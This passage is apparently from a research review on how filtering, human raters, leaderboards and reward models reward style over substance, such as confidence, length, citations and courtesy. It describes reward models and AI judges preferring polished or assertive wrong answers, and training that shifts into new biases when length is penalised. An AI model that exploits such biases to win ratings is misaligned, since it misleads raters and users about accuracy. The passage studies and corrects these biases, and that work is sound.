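*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) describes how word lists and classifiers filter out toxic text. The original version of C4, a large collection of web pages that many developers have used, dropped every page containing a word on a list of bad words. Perspective, a classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw, scores text between 0 and 1 based on how likely readers are to find profanity, insults, threats or attacks on someone's identity in it. The developer picks a threshold and discards every document that scores above it.

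A word list flags an insult even when a sociologist is only quoting it. Classifiers do better, but Longpre and colleagues note that Perspective labels some neutral text as toxic and reflects the values of the people who annotated its training comments. Those comments came from online forums, so developers who use Perspective apply forum standards of civility to the rest of the web. When filters remove whole documents, they also discard acceptable text. If one commenter on a health forum writes "That proves nothing, you idiot, knee pain comes and goes", the entire thread may be removed, including any polite corrections.

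Filtering's effect on the average argument depends on whether sound or weak arguments are more often blunt. If a filter deleted nine-tenths of the blunt text in the turmeric example, the share of weak arguments would stay at 50% in the even start. It would rise to about 75% in the skewed start, where sound arguments are mostly blunt, and fall to about 25% with the opposite skew. That deletion rate is a gross exaggeration, because most blunt text isn't toxic. Filters could therefore do as much as ratings to raise or lower the share of weak arguments, before any rater has seen an answer.

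Of 17 well-known models that Longpre and colleagues list, from BERT in 2018 to LLaMA in 2023, only four used a toxicity filter. All 17 used a quality filter, which keeps well-formed text or text resembling a chosen standard. For GPT-3, that standard included Wikipedia and books. If filtering made these models sound polished, the quality filter is the more likely cause, because it selects for an edited style, which unsound arguments can also have.

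The quality and toxicity classifiers also measure different things. Documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores on average than those with low toxicity scores. Books explain much of this difference, since they are well edited and contain plenty of swearing and sex. Neither score measures reasoning, so the result doesn't show that rude arguments are better.

### Training with and without the rude text

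Longpre and colleagues trained 28 language models, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on text collections that differed in age, sources or filtering. To test the filters, they removed different amounts of text from C4 and trained a new model on each filtered version. They then gave every model the same further training for each test. The table shows the average change in question-answering performance compared with a model trained on all of C4.

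| Text removed from C4 | Share kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic text | 92% | +1.7% |
| Lowest-quality text, mild filter | 73% | +1.2% |
| Lowest-quality text, strict filter | 46% | +0.7% |

The stricter the toxicity filter, the worse the models answered questions unrelated to toxicity. Longpre and colleagues caution that the models may have suffered from having less text. That doesn't fully explain the result, because the mild quality filter removed slightly more text than the toxicity filter at a threshold of 0.5 and improved the results. The toxic documents evidently contained something useful, or came from sources that did. The differences are small, though, and most models trained in 2026 are far larger than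 those tested.

The models trained on the text most heavily filtered for toxicity wrote the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at recognising toxicity, even after further training on labelled examples. The models best at recognising it were those trained on data from which the least toxic text had been removed. Quality filters, which favour edited writing, made models better at recognising toxic text but also more likely to write it.

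Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether later training changes the effect of toxic text in the training data. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean text from C4 plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, and they trained each version twice with different random starting values. Because they added the 4chan text without removing any C4, a loss of clean text cannot explain the results.

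A moderate amount of 4chan text slightly improved the models' general knowledge scores, and each increase in 4chan text made them better at detecting toxicity. The researchers also used probes, which are simple classifiers that try to predict a property from a model's internal activity. The probes separated toxic from harmless text better in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one, but only by about one percentage point on average.

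They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. They prompted the models to be respectful. They also used supervised fine-tuning, which trained the models on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trained them on preference data without a separate reward model. With steering, they shifted the models' internal activity away from the pattern associated with toxicity as the models wrote. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on prompts from ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups.

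| Treatment | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompting | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model without treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. The advantage was tiny for supervised fine-tuning and large for DPO and steering. Steering became less effective again with more than 10% 4chan text, and strong steering made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Li and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen plenty of toxic text represents toxicity as a more distinct concept, which later training can suppress without disturbing much else.

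These results count against the idea that models are courteous because their training text was filtered. Developers can get a courteous model from rude text, sometimes more easily than from clean text. But the results don't settle whether rude text would protect a model against laundering bad arguments. Even if abuse in the training text helps a model recognise abuse, heated arguments may not help it recognise bad arguments, because they may contain more insults than refutations. 4chan also differs from C4 in its topics, format and users as well as its manners.

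### Harm in polite wording

The toxicity scores themselves have a blind spot where laundering is concerned. Consider two pieces of advice to someone with rheumatoid arthritis:

> I can see how tired you are of the side effects, and you deserve to feel well. Many people find they can gently let go of their tablets once turmeric begins to help.

> With respect for those who disagree, 80% of patients in our survey improved within a month. It would seem reasonable to conclude that prescription drugs are no longer needed.

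The first presents harmful advice as kindness. The second looks like careful reasoning, but it has no comparison group, and improvement on turmeric would not show that stopping the drugs is safe. Neither contains profanity, an insult, a threat or an identity attack, so a filter that works as intended would keep both. People can also express contempt for a group as concern for its welfare or through a calm presentation of selected statistics. ToxiGen was built partly to capture such implicit hate speech, so tests of whether a model can recognise toxicity cover some politely worded hostility.

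Tests of what a model writes are less sensitive to it. Both experiments scored the models' own text with Perspective. If steering led a model to stop insulting a minority and express the same prejudice in gentle, reasonable-sounding prose, its toxicity score would fall and the steering would appear to have worked. The published scores don't show that this happened, but they could not distinguish it from a real change in what the model claimed.

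Neither experiment tested whether the models could tell a sound argument from an unsound one, or how often their own arguments were sound. Question answering comes closest, but a model can know many facts and still accept the niece's reasoning about her aunt. A more direct test would train four models on forum threads in which people dispute a claim. The first would get the full threads, the second would get them without the rude comments, and the third would get them with the same number of comments deleted at random, to control for the loss of text. The fourth would get threads whose rude comments had been reworded politely with their objections intact. All four would then look for flaws in new arguments, each presented in a courteous and a blunt version. If removing the rude comments hurt performance more than random deletion did, the rude comments contained useful criticism. If the model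 trained on the reworded threads did as well as the one trained on the full threads, the models needed the criticism but not the rudeness.

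## What human raters reward when they compare answers

A rater who prefers a courteous answer with a weak argument may have noticed the weakness and liked the answer anyway, or may have missed it because the answer was polite. Developers could address the first case by asking raters to give more weight to accuracy. That wouldn't help in the second case, because the rater already believes the answer is accurate.

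### Confident answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had different people rate chatbot answers and check them for faults. The answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions. One group scored each answer from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. The other marked which of ten faults each answer had, such as a factual error, a contradiction or a refusal of a reasonable request.

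Refusals lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Raters also had trouble judging one fault at a time. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer to a different question as an attention check. Raters rightly called it irrelevant, but also marked it as less factual, though its claims were just as true. The researchers suspect that people form a quick impression of an answer and let it influence every other judgement.

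If a bad impression makes raters see errors that aren't there, a good one might make them miss real errors. To test this, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" way, in an authoritative and persuasive way, in words a child would understand, or in an expert's technical terms. Raters looked for errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully checked a smaller set of answers themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, that each group marked as containing a factual error.

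| Manner requested | Raters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Assertive answers had errors about twice as often as uncertain ones, but raters reported errors in them less than a third as often. Raters reported errors at 57% of the researchers' rate for uncertain answers and only 9% of the researchers' rate for assertive ones. Complex language did not significantly change how many factual errors raters reported.

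This is good evidence that a confident manner can hide errors from raters, but manner wasn't the only difference between the answers. The uncertain answers also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers knew what they were testing when they checked answers themselves, and they concede that their ratings are not strictly unbiased.

Raters who first checked an answer for specific faults gave overall scores that reflected those faults more closely. Asking raters to look for errors before they choose may therefore make accuracy count for more. But this can only help with errors they find, and they found few in the assertive answers.

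### Why uncertain answers score badly

Raters gave the uncertain answers the lowest overall scores. Across all the answers, scores for quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68. This seems to support DeVilling's view that raters punish doubt.

However, many of the uncertain answers were also less useful. Telling models to sound uncertain raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, one model told to sound uncertain said it didn't know much about that and described how to make regular gin instead. The same model gave a recipe when told to sound assertive. A rater who prefers the recipe may have nothing against honest doubt. A fairer comparison would use the same recipe twice, once with a note that the amount of sugar is a guess.

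In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the hedged answers that people preferred addressed the question. Raters may tolerate hedging when it comes with a useful answer but dislike it when it replaces one.

### Subtracting style from a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A research group called LMSYS started it, and the company that later took it over was called LMArena and is now Arena. The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each model a strength score based on its wins and losses. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group added terms for length and formatting:

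log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × (style difference).

For length, LMSYS first calculated the style difference as (length of A − length of B)/(length of A + length of B). A gap of 20 tokens, or word pieces, gives 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20. LMSYS then rescaled the result so that different features were comparable. A regression estimates the strengths and γ together from the votes, and the style-controlled ranking uses only the strengths. The estimated γ was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text.

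Suppose a wordy model beats a terse one in 55% of votes, and its answers are always one rescaled unit longer. A 55% chance of winning is a log-odds of 0.20. Length accounts for 0.25, which is more than the whole lead. Subtracting it leaves −0.05, so the formula predicts that the wordy model would win 49% of the time if both models' answers were the same length.

The table shows how some real models' ranks moved in August 2024.

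| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The estimates depend on which other features the regression includes. When LMSYS left out length, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, probably because answers with lists also tend to be long. The regression also doesn't measure the substance of each answer, which can distort the estimates in the same way. A step-by-step explanation makes an answer to a maths problem longer and often better, so some of the apparent reward for length may be a reward for explaining. LMSYS acknowledges this and says it wants to run randomised trials.

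Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, runs a similar ranking in which people compare answers during their own conversations. According to the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rival won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

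Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects they unconsciously take the wait as a sign of careful thought. Some models do use that time to reason, but the versions of Claude that reasoned longer had a clear advantage only on harder requests. If Scale AI is right, people can reward the appearance of effort even when the effort adds little. The company cautions that something it didn't measure could explain the pattern.

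### Whether the leaderboard controls for tone

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to tone. An AI classifier sorted answers into five groups, from very negative (angry or sarcastic) to very positive (extremely enthusiastic). Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time.

Tone mattered much less once the regression controlled for length and formatting. The coefficients were 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral one and −0.043 for a negative one, compared with 0.238 for length. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena thinks this is because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them and are pleased when it does.

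These results are about cheerfulness, which is different from politeness. "I'm afraid that may not be right" is polite but not cheerful. Answers grouped by tone can also differ in accuracy, as the operators' examples show. Their example of a very negative answer responds to a trick question about when Egypt was carried across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. It correctly says this never happened and calls the question nonsense. Their example of a negative answer scolds the user for specifying that Sally is a girl, then says she has seven sisters when the correct answer to the puzzle is one. If voters disliked both answers, they might have been punishing rudeness in the first and a mistake in the second.

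The operators promised to add sentiment control to every category of the leaderboard soon. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists no such change between July 2025 and late October 2026, and its *FAQ* mentions style control but not sentiment, so a cheerful tone probably still helps a model's rank. The company corrected for two other biases in May 2026, after it began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats. Voters in those comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. The ranking for models that search the web has used the plain formula by default since August 2025, because style affects votes differently there.

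Arena's style control doesn't include tone, but researchers could add it themselves. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* is free code for calculating the rankings, and it accepts extra features such as the ones used for style control. Researchers could score the answers in Arena's public voting data for politeness and estimate a coefficient. Like the other style coefficients, it could partly reflect quality, since polite answers may also be better.

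### Citations that do not support the claim

Citations can make an argument look stronger without improving it. For *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues collected more than 12,000 votes on answers from chatbots that search the web, and answers with more citations tended to win. To find out whether the citations had to be relevant, they used an AI system to compare claims with the web pages cited for them in about 800 conversations.

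The coefficient was 0.285 for citations that supported their claim and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. If two answers were otherwise equal, one extra unit of either kind of citation on the rescaled measure would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. An answer claiming that turmeric cures knee pain would therefore gain about as much from a link to a page on growing turmeric as from a link to a clinical trial.

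A preference for irrelevant citations is closer to laundering than a preference for length is, because readers take a citation as a sign that there is evidence for the claim. But the study shows a correlation and doesn't involve tone. Answers with many irrelevant citations may have been more thorough in other ways, and the AI system may have misjudged some of the pages. To test whether the links themselves win votes, researchers could replace the relevant links in an answer with irrelevant ones and show each version to different people.

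### How well raters know their own preferences

An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives reason to doubt raters' own explanations of whether they preferred an answer for its tone or its substance. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers and then explained each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

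Psychologists use the term choice blindness for people's failure to notice that their choice has been swapped for one they rejected. People often defend the choice they didn't make. One participant had picked a reasonable answer that mentioned the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, for giving "specific and accurate information".

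The 91% figure makes written reasons weak evidence about the style-substance confound. A rater who can praise the accuracy of a false answer they rejected could also credit a courteous answer with good reasoning when they really liked its courtesy. The figure doesn't mean that 91% of ratings are worthless, because participants made their choices before the swap. The explanation page also didn't show the two answers side by side, and someone can choose for a good reason and soon forget which of two unfamiliar texts they chose.

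Participants in Wu's study agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, perhaps because the answers in many pairs were close in quality. Unreliable labels still matter for style, because Wu found that reward models relied more on length when more of their training labels had been randomly flipped.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings don't express a preference, because people with no opinion make one up when asked. In one public dataset, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

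In one dataset, people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. Those who rated similar requests inconsistently also gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points out of 100. For 18.6% of requests, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful.

It isn't clear that the new verdicts are better. Someone who rates almost everything as extremely harmful has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly favor strict raters. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering would improve reward models. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another. Raters in this dataset judged single requests, so the 18.6% figure can't be applied to comparisons between answers.

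Their test of wording is more relevant to laundering. One person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", but gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. The second request describes much the same sabotage in the language of an engineering brief. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. That figure includes differences in both directions, so it shows that wording can affect harm ratings, but not that bland wording generally makes a request seem safer.

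### Telling help from distraction

Lambert's objection to the phrase "just style" applies to much of this evidence. Headings help a reader find a step in a set of instructions, and a niece who asks about her aunt's knee may want some kindness along with the facts. People also don't seem to reward length blindly. In Miroyan and colleagues' data, the coefficient for length was 0.334 overall but only 0.156 for simple factual questions, where a long answer is less useful. If two answers are equally sound, there is nothing wrong with voting for the more courteous one.

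The objection doesn't apply when style changes what raters believe about the facts. Hosking and colleagues' raters may have enjoyed the assertive answers, but that doesn't justify reporting fewer errors in them when they actually contained more. Irrelevant citations may look tidy, but they don't help anyone check a claim.

To test whether courteous wording helps raters judge an argument or distracts them from the reasoning, researchers need arguments they already know to be sound or faulty. They would write a courteous and a blunt version of each, show each rater one version at random, and ask whether the argument is sound and how much the rater likes it. The table gives invented results for raters who accept 70% of sound arguments and 30% of faulty ones when the wording is blunt.

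| Wording and its effect | Sound arguments accepted | Faulty arguments accepted | Correct judgements, if half are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Courteous, and it helps | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Courteous, and it only adds trust | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| Courteous, and it misleads | 70% | 50% | 60% |

Raters' false positive rate is the share of faulty arguments they accept. It falls if courtesy makes them read more carefully and rises if courtesy distracts them. A simple vote for the better answer can't distinguish these cases, because raters might prefer the courteous version in both.

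Neither Hosking and colleagues nor Arena ran this test for politeness. Hosking and colleagues varied confidence, Arena measured cheerfulness, and the polite answers in Lee and colleagues' experiment were also less confident. Writing the pairs is the difficult part. Researchers can usually add thanks and sympathy without changing an argument, but a hedge such as "may" has to appear in both versions or neither. People who don't know the study's purpose could then list the claims and reasons in each version, and the researchers would discard any pair whose lists differed.

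The same experiment could test whether time pressure causes the problem. Half the raters would get a few minutes per argument, and the rest would get an hour and links to reliable sources. If courtesy raised the false positive rate only among the hurried raters, developers could fix the problem by paying for more time. If it raised the rate in both groups, it might be better to have raters judge the reasoning from a plain list of claims and reasons, with the courtesy removed.

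## Tests of reward models and AI judges for bias towards style

A reward model will score any text, so researchers can test it for bias more directly than they can test a human rater. In the basic test, they pair a correct answer in a plain style with a wrong answer in a polished style and record which scores higher. They have mostly varied length, formatting or confidence, and rarely politeness.

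### Plain and correct against polished and wrong

In the opening example of *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), one reward model gave 4.48 points to the correct statement that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the statement wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong statement raised its score to 4.66.

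Their benchmark repeats this kind of comparison for about 1,300 prompts in chat, maths, code and safety. For the chat prompts, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and people checked both versions. For maths and code, they sampled many answers and kept a right one and a wrong one. GPT-4o then wrote each answer in three styles: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each correct version with each wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

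| | Wrong, short | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Correct, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Correct, detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Hard accuracy is how often a reward model scores a correct answer above a wrong one written in a more elaborate style. Guessing would get 50%. Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024, and the table shows four of them.

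| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best average, but it still missed a quarter of the errors when both answers had the same style. Its hard accuracy was only 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code.

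A reward model can also score well on the hard comparisons because it is biased towards plainer answers. A model that always chose the plainer answer would get 100% on the hard comparisons and 0% on the easy ones, and SOLAR's scores tend towards this pattern. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) points out that a reward model that judges content should do well on all three kinds of comparison. The gap between easy and hard accuracy is therefore a better sign of style bias than hard accuracy alone.

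The grid doesn't separate style from substance perfectly, because the short answers are summaries. In chat, correct short answers average 40 tokens and correct detailed ones average 351, so the summaries must leave things out. A grid for courtesy could avoid this problem by adding only thanks and sympathy to an answer.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest hard accuracies, for five open reward models with up to 8 billion parameters. The scores ranged from 44.6% to 60.0% and averaged 52.5%. They are weak evidence that reward models in general have become less sensitive to style. Two of the five, RM-Mistral-7B and InternLM2-7B, also appear in the 2024 results, where they scored about 10 and 13 points lower, so the two papers probably average over the prompts differently.

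One proposed solution is to have a reward model score correctness and verbosity separately, as Nemotron does. When Liu and colleagues plotted these scores, correct and wrong answers were clearly separated only for safety prompts. In maths and code, the correctness scores overlapped heavily, and a separate correctness score doesn't help if the reward model can't detect errors.

### What a hedge costs

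*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models give lower scores to answers that express doubt. It compared a correct answer that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" with a wrong answer stated flatly. The five reward models included Skywork-V2-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. The table shows how often the hedged correct answer scored higher. The last column shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the correct answer was hedged instead of stated flatly.

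| Reward model | School maths | Academic subjects | Plausible wrong answers | Mixed reasoning | Cost of hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 26.5% | 46.3% | 66.8% | 43.0% | 27.1 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B | 47.1% | 55.6% | 62.8% | 46.7% | 23.1 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-0.6B | 25.4% | 30.9% | 24.4% | 31.7% | 30.6 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 35.1% | 56.8% | 77.7% | 38.6% | 22.6 |
| DeBERTa (older) | 32.0% | 46.0% | 40.1% | 42.3% | 9.4 |

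On school maths, the top-ranked reward model scored a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one almost three-quarters of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher in only 0.7% of the maths pairs, although a wrong answer is surely better with a hedge than without one. Even on questions it couldn't answer itself, it scored the unhedged version of the correct answer higher at least 87% of the time.

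These results fit DeVilling's view that training on ratings rewards confidence, but they don't fit a general preference for politeness. The test used only one kind of hedge, though. "I'm not entirely sure" expresses doubt about the speaker's own answer, whereas "I can see why you'd think so, but" softens a disagreement without making the answer less certain. A reward model might give lower scores for the first kind and higher scores for the second.

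In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favor answers that state high confidence. They told the reward models that answers would end with a confidence rating, then added a high rating (7 to 10) to one copy of an answer and a low rating (0 to 3) to another. The copy with the high rating consistently scored higher, whether people had preferred or rejected the answer. When the rejected answer had the high rating and the preferred answer had the low one, the reward models picked the rejected answer much more often than before. Length and content can't explain this, because only the ratings changed. But few chatbots end an answer with a confidence rating, and such a rating is neither polite nor rude.

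Biases can also reverse from one generation of reward models to the next. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models preferred correct solutions to school maths problems over wrong ones. The correct solutions were either concise or rewritten to be nearly three times as long. The older DeBERTa model picked the correct solution 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was long. For AllenAI's newer model, the figures were 81.2% and 56.2%. All the newer models were less accurate when the correct solution was long. Their developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers and evidently overcorrected. A preference for courtesy in one reward model would therefore not show that others share it.

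### AI judges and missed fallacies

In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a similar test for AI judges, JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12 biases. For each bias, they took 500 pairs of answers that people had compared and added a feature that shouldn't matter, such as an invented citation or an emphatic tone. They then used a strong model to check that the better answer was still better, and discarded the pairs that failed. They count only pairs that a judge got right before the change, so a wrong verdict afterwards reflects the added feature rather than the judge's ignorance.

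Their examples all use a simple arithmetic question. For assertiveness, the wrong answer reads "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9." For sentiment, the correct answer begins with "Regrettably", while the wrong one calls its conclusion wonderful and exciting. They tested 11 judges that write out their verdicts and 7 that only give scores, and found substantial assertiveness and sentiment biases, though the pattern varied between judges.

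The benchmark's 12 biases don't include courtesy. The closest is sentiment, which covers cheerfulness, and sycophancy here means agreeing with or flattering the user. A courteous version might read, "With respect to those who see it differently, 0.11 is the larger number."

Zhou and colleagues also exclude missed fallacies. An earlier benchmark, CALM, had treated "fallacy oversight", where a judge overlooks a flaw in the reasoning, as a bias. One example is the claim that the square root of 36 is 7 because 7 times 7 is 36. Zhou and colleagues classify missing such a flaw as an error of judgement, because the judge isn't favouring an irrelevant feature but has failed to see that the answer is bad.

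The distinction is useful, but laundering fits both categories. If a judge rejects the turmeric anecdote in its rude form but accepts it after a courteous rewrite, the courtesy has caused the judge to miss a fallacy. JudgeBiasBench's method would detect this if courtesy were added to its twelve biases. It would rightly exclude fallacies that the judge misses even in the rude version, because the courtesy did not hide those.

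In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained small reward models on two sets of human preferences and described every answer with 84 features, including four measures of politeness or impoliteness. They then trained another model to predict from these features which comparisons the reward models would get right. The shortcuts they emphasise are length, compliance with the request and, in the data set with answers from 21 chatbots, which chatbot wrote the answer. The reward models had learned to recognise the manner of chatbots that people tended to like, and they did worse on unseen pairs in which a less popular chatbot had given the better answer. A chatbot's usual manner includes its courtesy among other things, so a test that varies one feature at a time could underestimate the effect of the whole manner.

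### Training on pairs that differ in one way

The most direct fix is to add training pairs that break the link between style and quality. Leng and colleagues did this for confidence ratings by training the reward model to prefer a high rating on answers people had chosen and a low rating on answers people had rejected. The corrected reward model then preferred the low rating on rejected answers.

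That method requires knowing which feature to correct. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, try to avoid this. Their system, Crome, starts from the qualities that should matter:

1. A language model lists the qualities that make an answer to the question good, such as accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites an existing answer to make one of these qualities better or worse, changing as little else as possible. The training data label the better version as preferred.
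3. The system takes pairs of answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, so the data label the pair a tie.
4. It keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and trains on these together with the original comparisons.

For the turmeric question, the language model might remove only the remark that the aunt's recovery could be chance from the courteous, sound post. The reward model would learn that the edited post is worse, though just as courteous. A tie could pair the courteous post with the rude one under a question about mending a bicycle tyre, to teach the reward model not to reward the difference in manners there.

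Srivastava and colleagues give length and formatting as examples of misleading features, but their method doesn't need a list of such features, so in principle it would cover courtesy too. It needs a language model that can recognise bad reasoning. If that model also treats one recovery as proof that turmeric works, it can't write the pairs that would teach a reward model otherwise. The rewrites may also change tone by accident, since a more accurate answer about turmeric will often contain more hedges. The ties are meant to offset this, but a reward model could learn to ignore courtesy in useless answers and still reward it in relevant ones.

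Crome improved average accuracy on the RewardBench test by up to 5.4 percentage points, with gains of up to 13.2 in safety and 7.2 in reasoning. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that in RewardBench's maths problems, the preferred answer often puts its result in a box, while the rejected one puts it after the words "# Answer". A reward model can therefore do well on these problems by recognising the format, which is a reason for caution about Crome's reasoning gain.

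### Editing a bias out of the score

Developers can also correct a reward model without retraining it. The model turns each answer into a list of numbers, h, and uses a weighted sum of them as the score. Fein and colleagues averaged h over answers with a hedge and over the same answers without it. They took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging, and removed the component of h in that direction before scoring. The average penalty for a hedge fell from 22.6 points to almost nothing, while accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

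The same method failed for agreement with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the five models favored the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a single direction reduced this, but it also reduced agreement with users who were right or made the model worse in some other way. Courtesy could be as easy to isolate as hedging, or it could overlap with things a good answer should do, as agreement does.

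BiasReducer extends this approach to several features and decides which ones to correct for each new set of answers. It works in three steps:

1. It learns to detect features such as length and confidence from natural differences between answers and from rewrites that change one feature on purpose.
2. For each feature, it finds the direction C in which h tends to change along with the feature, and reduces the score's dependence on that direction. The new weights are w − λ(w·C / C·C)C, where λ sets the strength of the correction. It chooses the λ that changes the scores most without costing more than a fixed amount of accuracy on held-out comparisons.
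3. For a new set of answers, it ranks the features by how closely the scores follow them and by how much each correction would change the scores. It then applies the top-ranked corrections. This step doesn't require knowing which answers people preferred.

The second step can make the reward model penalize courtesy itself. Suppose h contains only two numbers, one for soundness and one for courtesy, and the reward model gives one point for each. A blunt, sound post and a courteous, faulty one then tie at 1 point. Suppose also that courteous posts in the data tend to be sounder, so that C is (0.5, 1). With λ at 1, the weights change from (1, 1) to (0.4, −0.2). The blunt, sound post now beats the courteous, faulty one by 0.4 to −0.2, as a developer worried about laundering would want. But a post that is both sound and courteous scores only 0.2, less than the same reasoning put bluntly. The correction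 has made the scores uncorrelated with courtesy across the data by giving courtesy a negative weight. Fein and colleagues' method largely avoids this problem because the answers they compare are identical except for the hedge.

Applying several corrections at once raised average hard accuracy on RM-Bench from 52.5% to 60.8%. Agreement with voters rose by 18.0 points, to about 51%, on a set of Arena votes in which style conflicts with the voters' choice. The gain on JudgeBiasBench was 6.9 points. When Liu, Miao and colleagues used one of the corrected reward models to train chatbots or choose among their answers, the answers were less wordy and less sycophantic, and an AI judge rated their quality about the same.

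*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that other corrections consistently raised hard accuracy on RM-Bench but lowered easy accuracy, and treats the drop as a drawback. It may not be one, because a reward model that favours elaborate style gets some easy comparisons right for the wrong reason, and removing the bias should remove those successes. A fall in normal accuracy, where both answers have the same style, would be clearer evidence of damage.

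### When one correction feeds another bias

If training can no longer raise the score by making answers longer, it may raise it in another way. *Reward Bias Substitution* demonstrates this with a small Llama model trained on the scores of Skywork-V2-Llama-8B. The researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens of an answer, and ran each version four times. The table compares training with no penalty to training with the 8-point penalty.

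| Measure | No length penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
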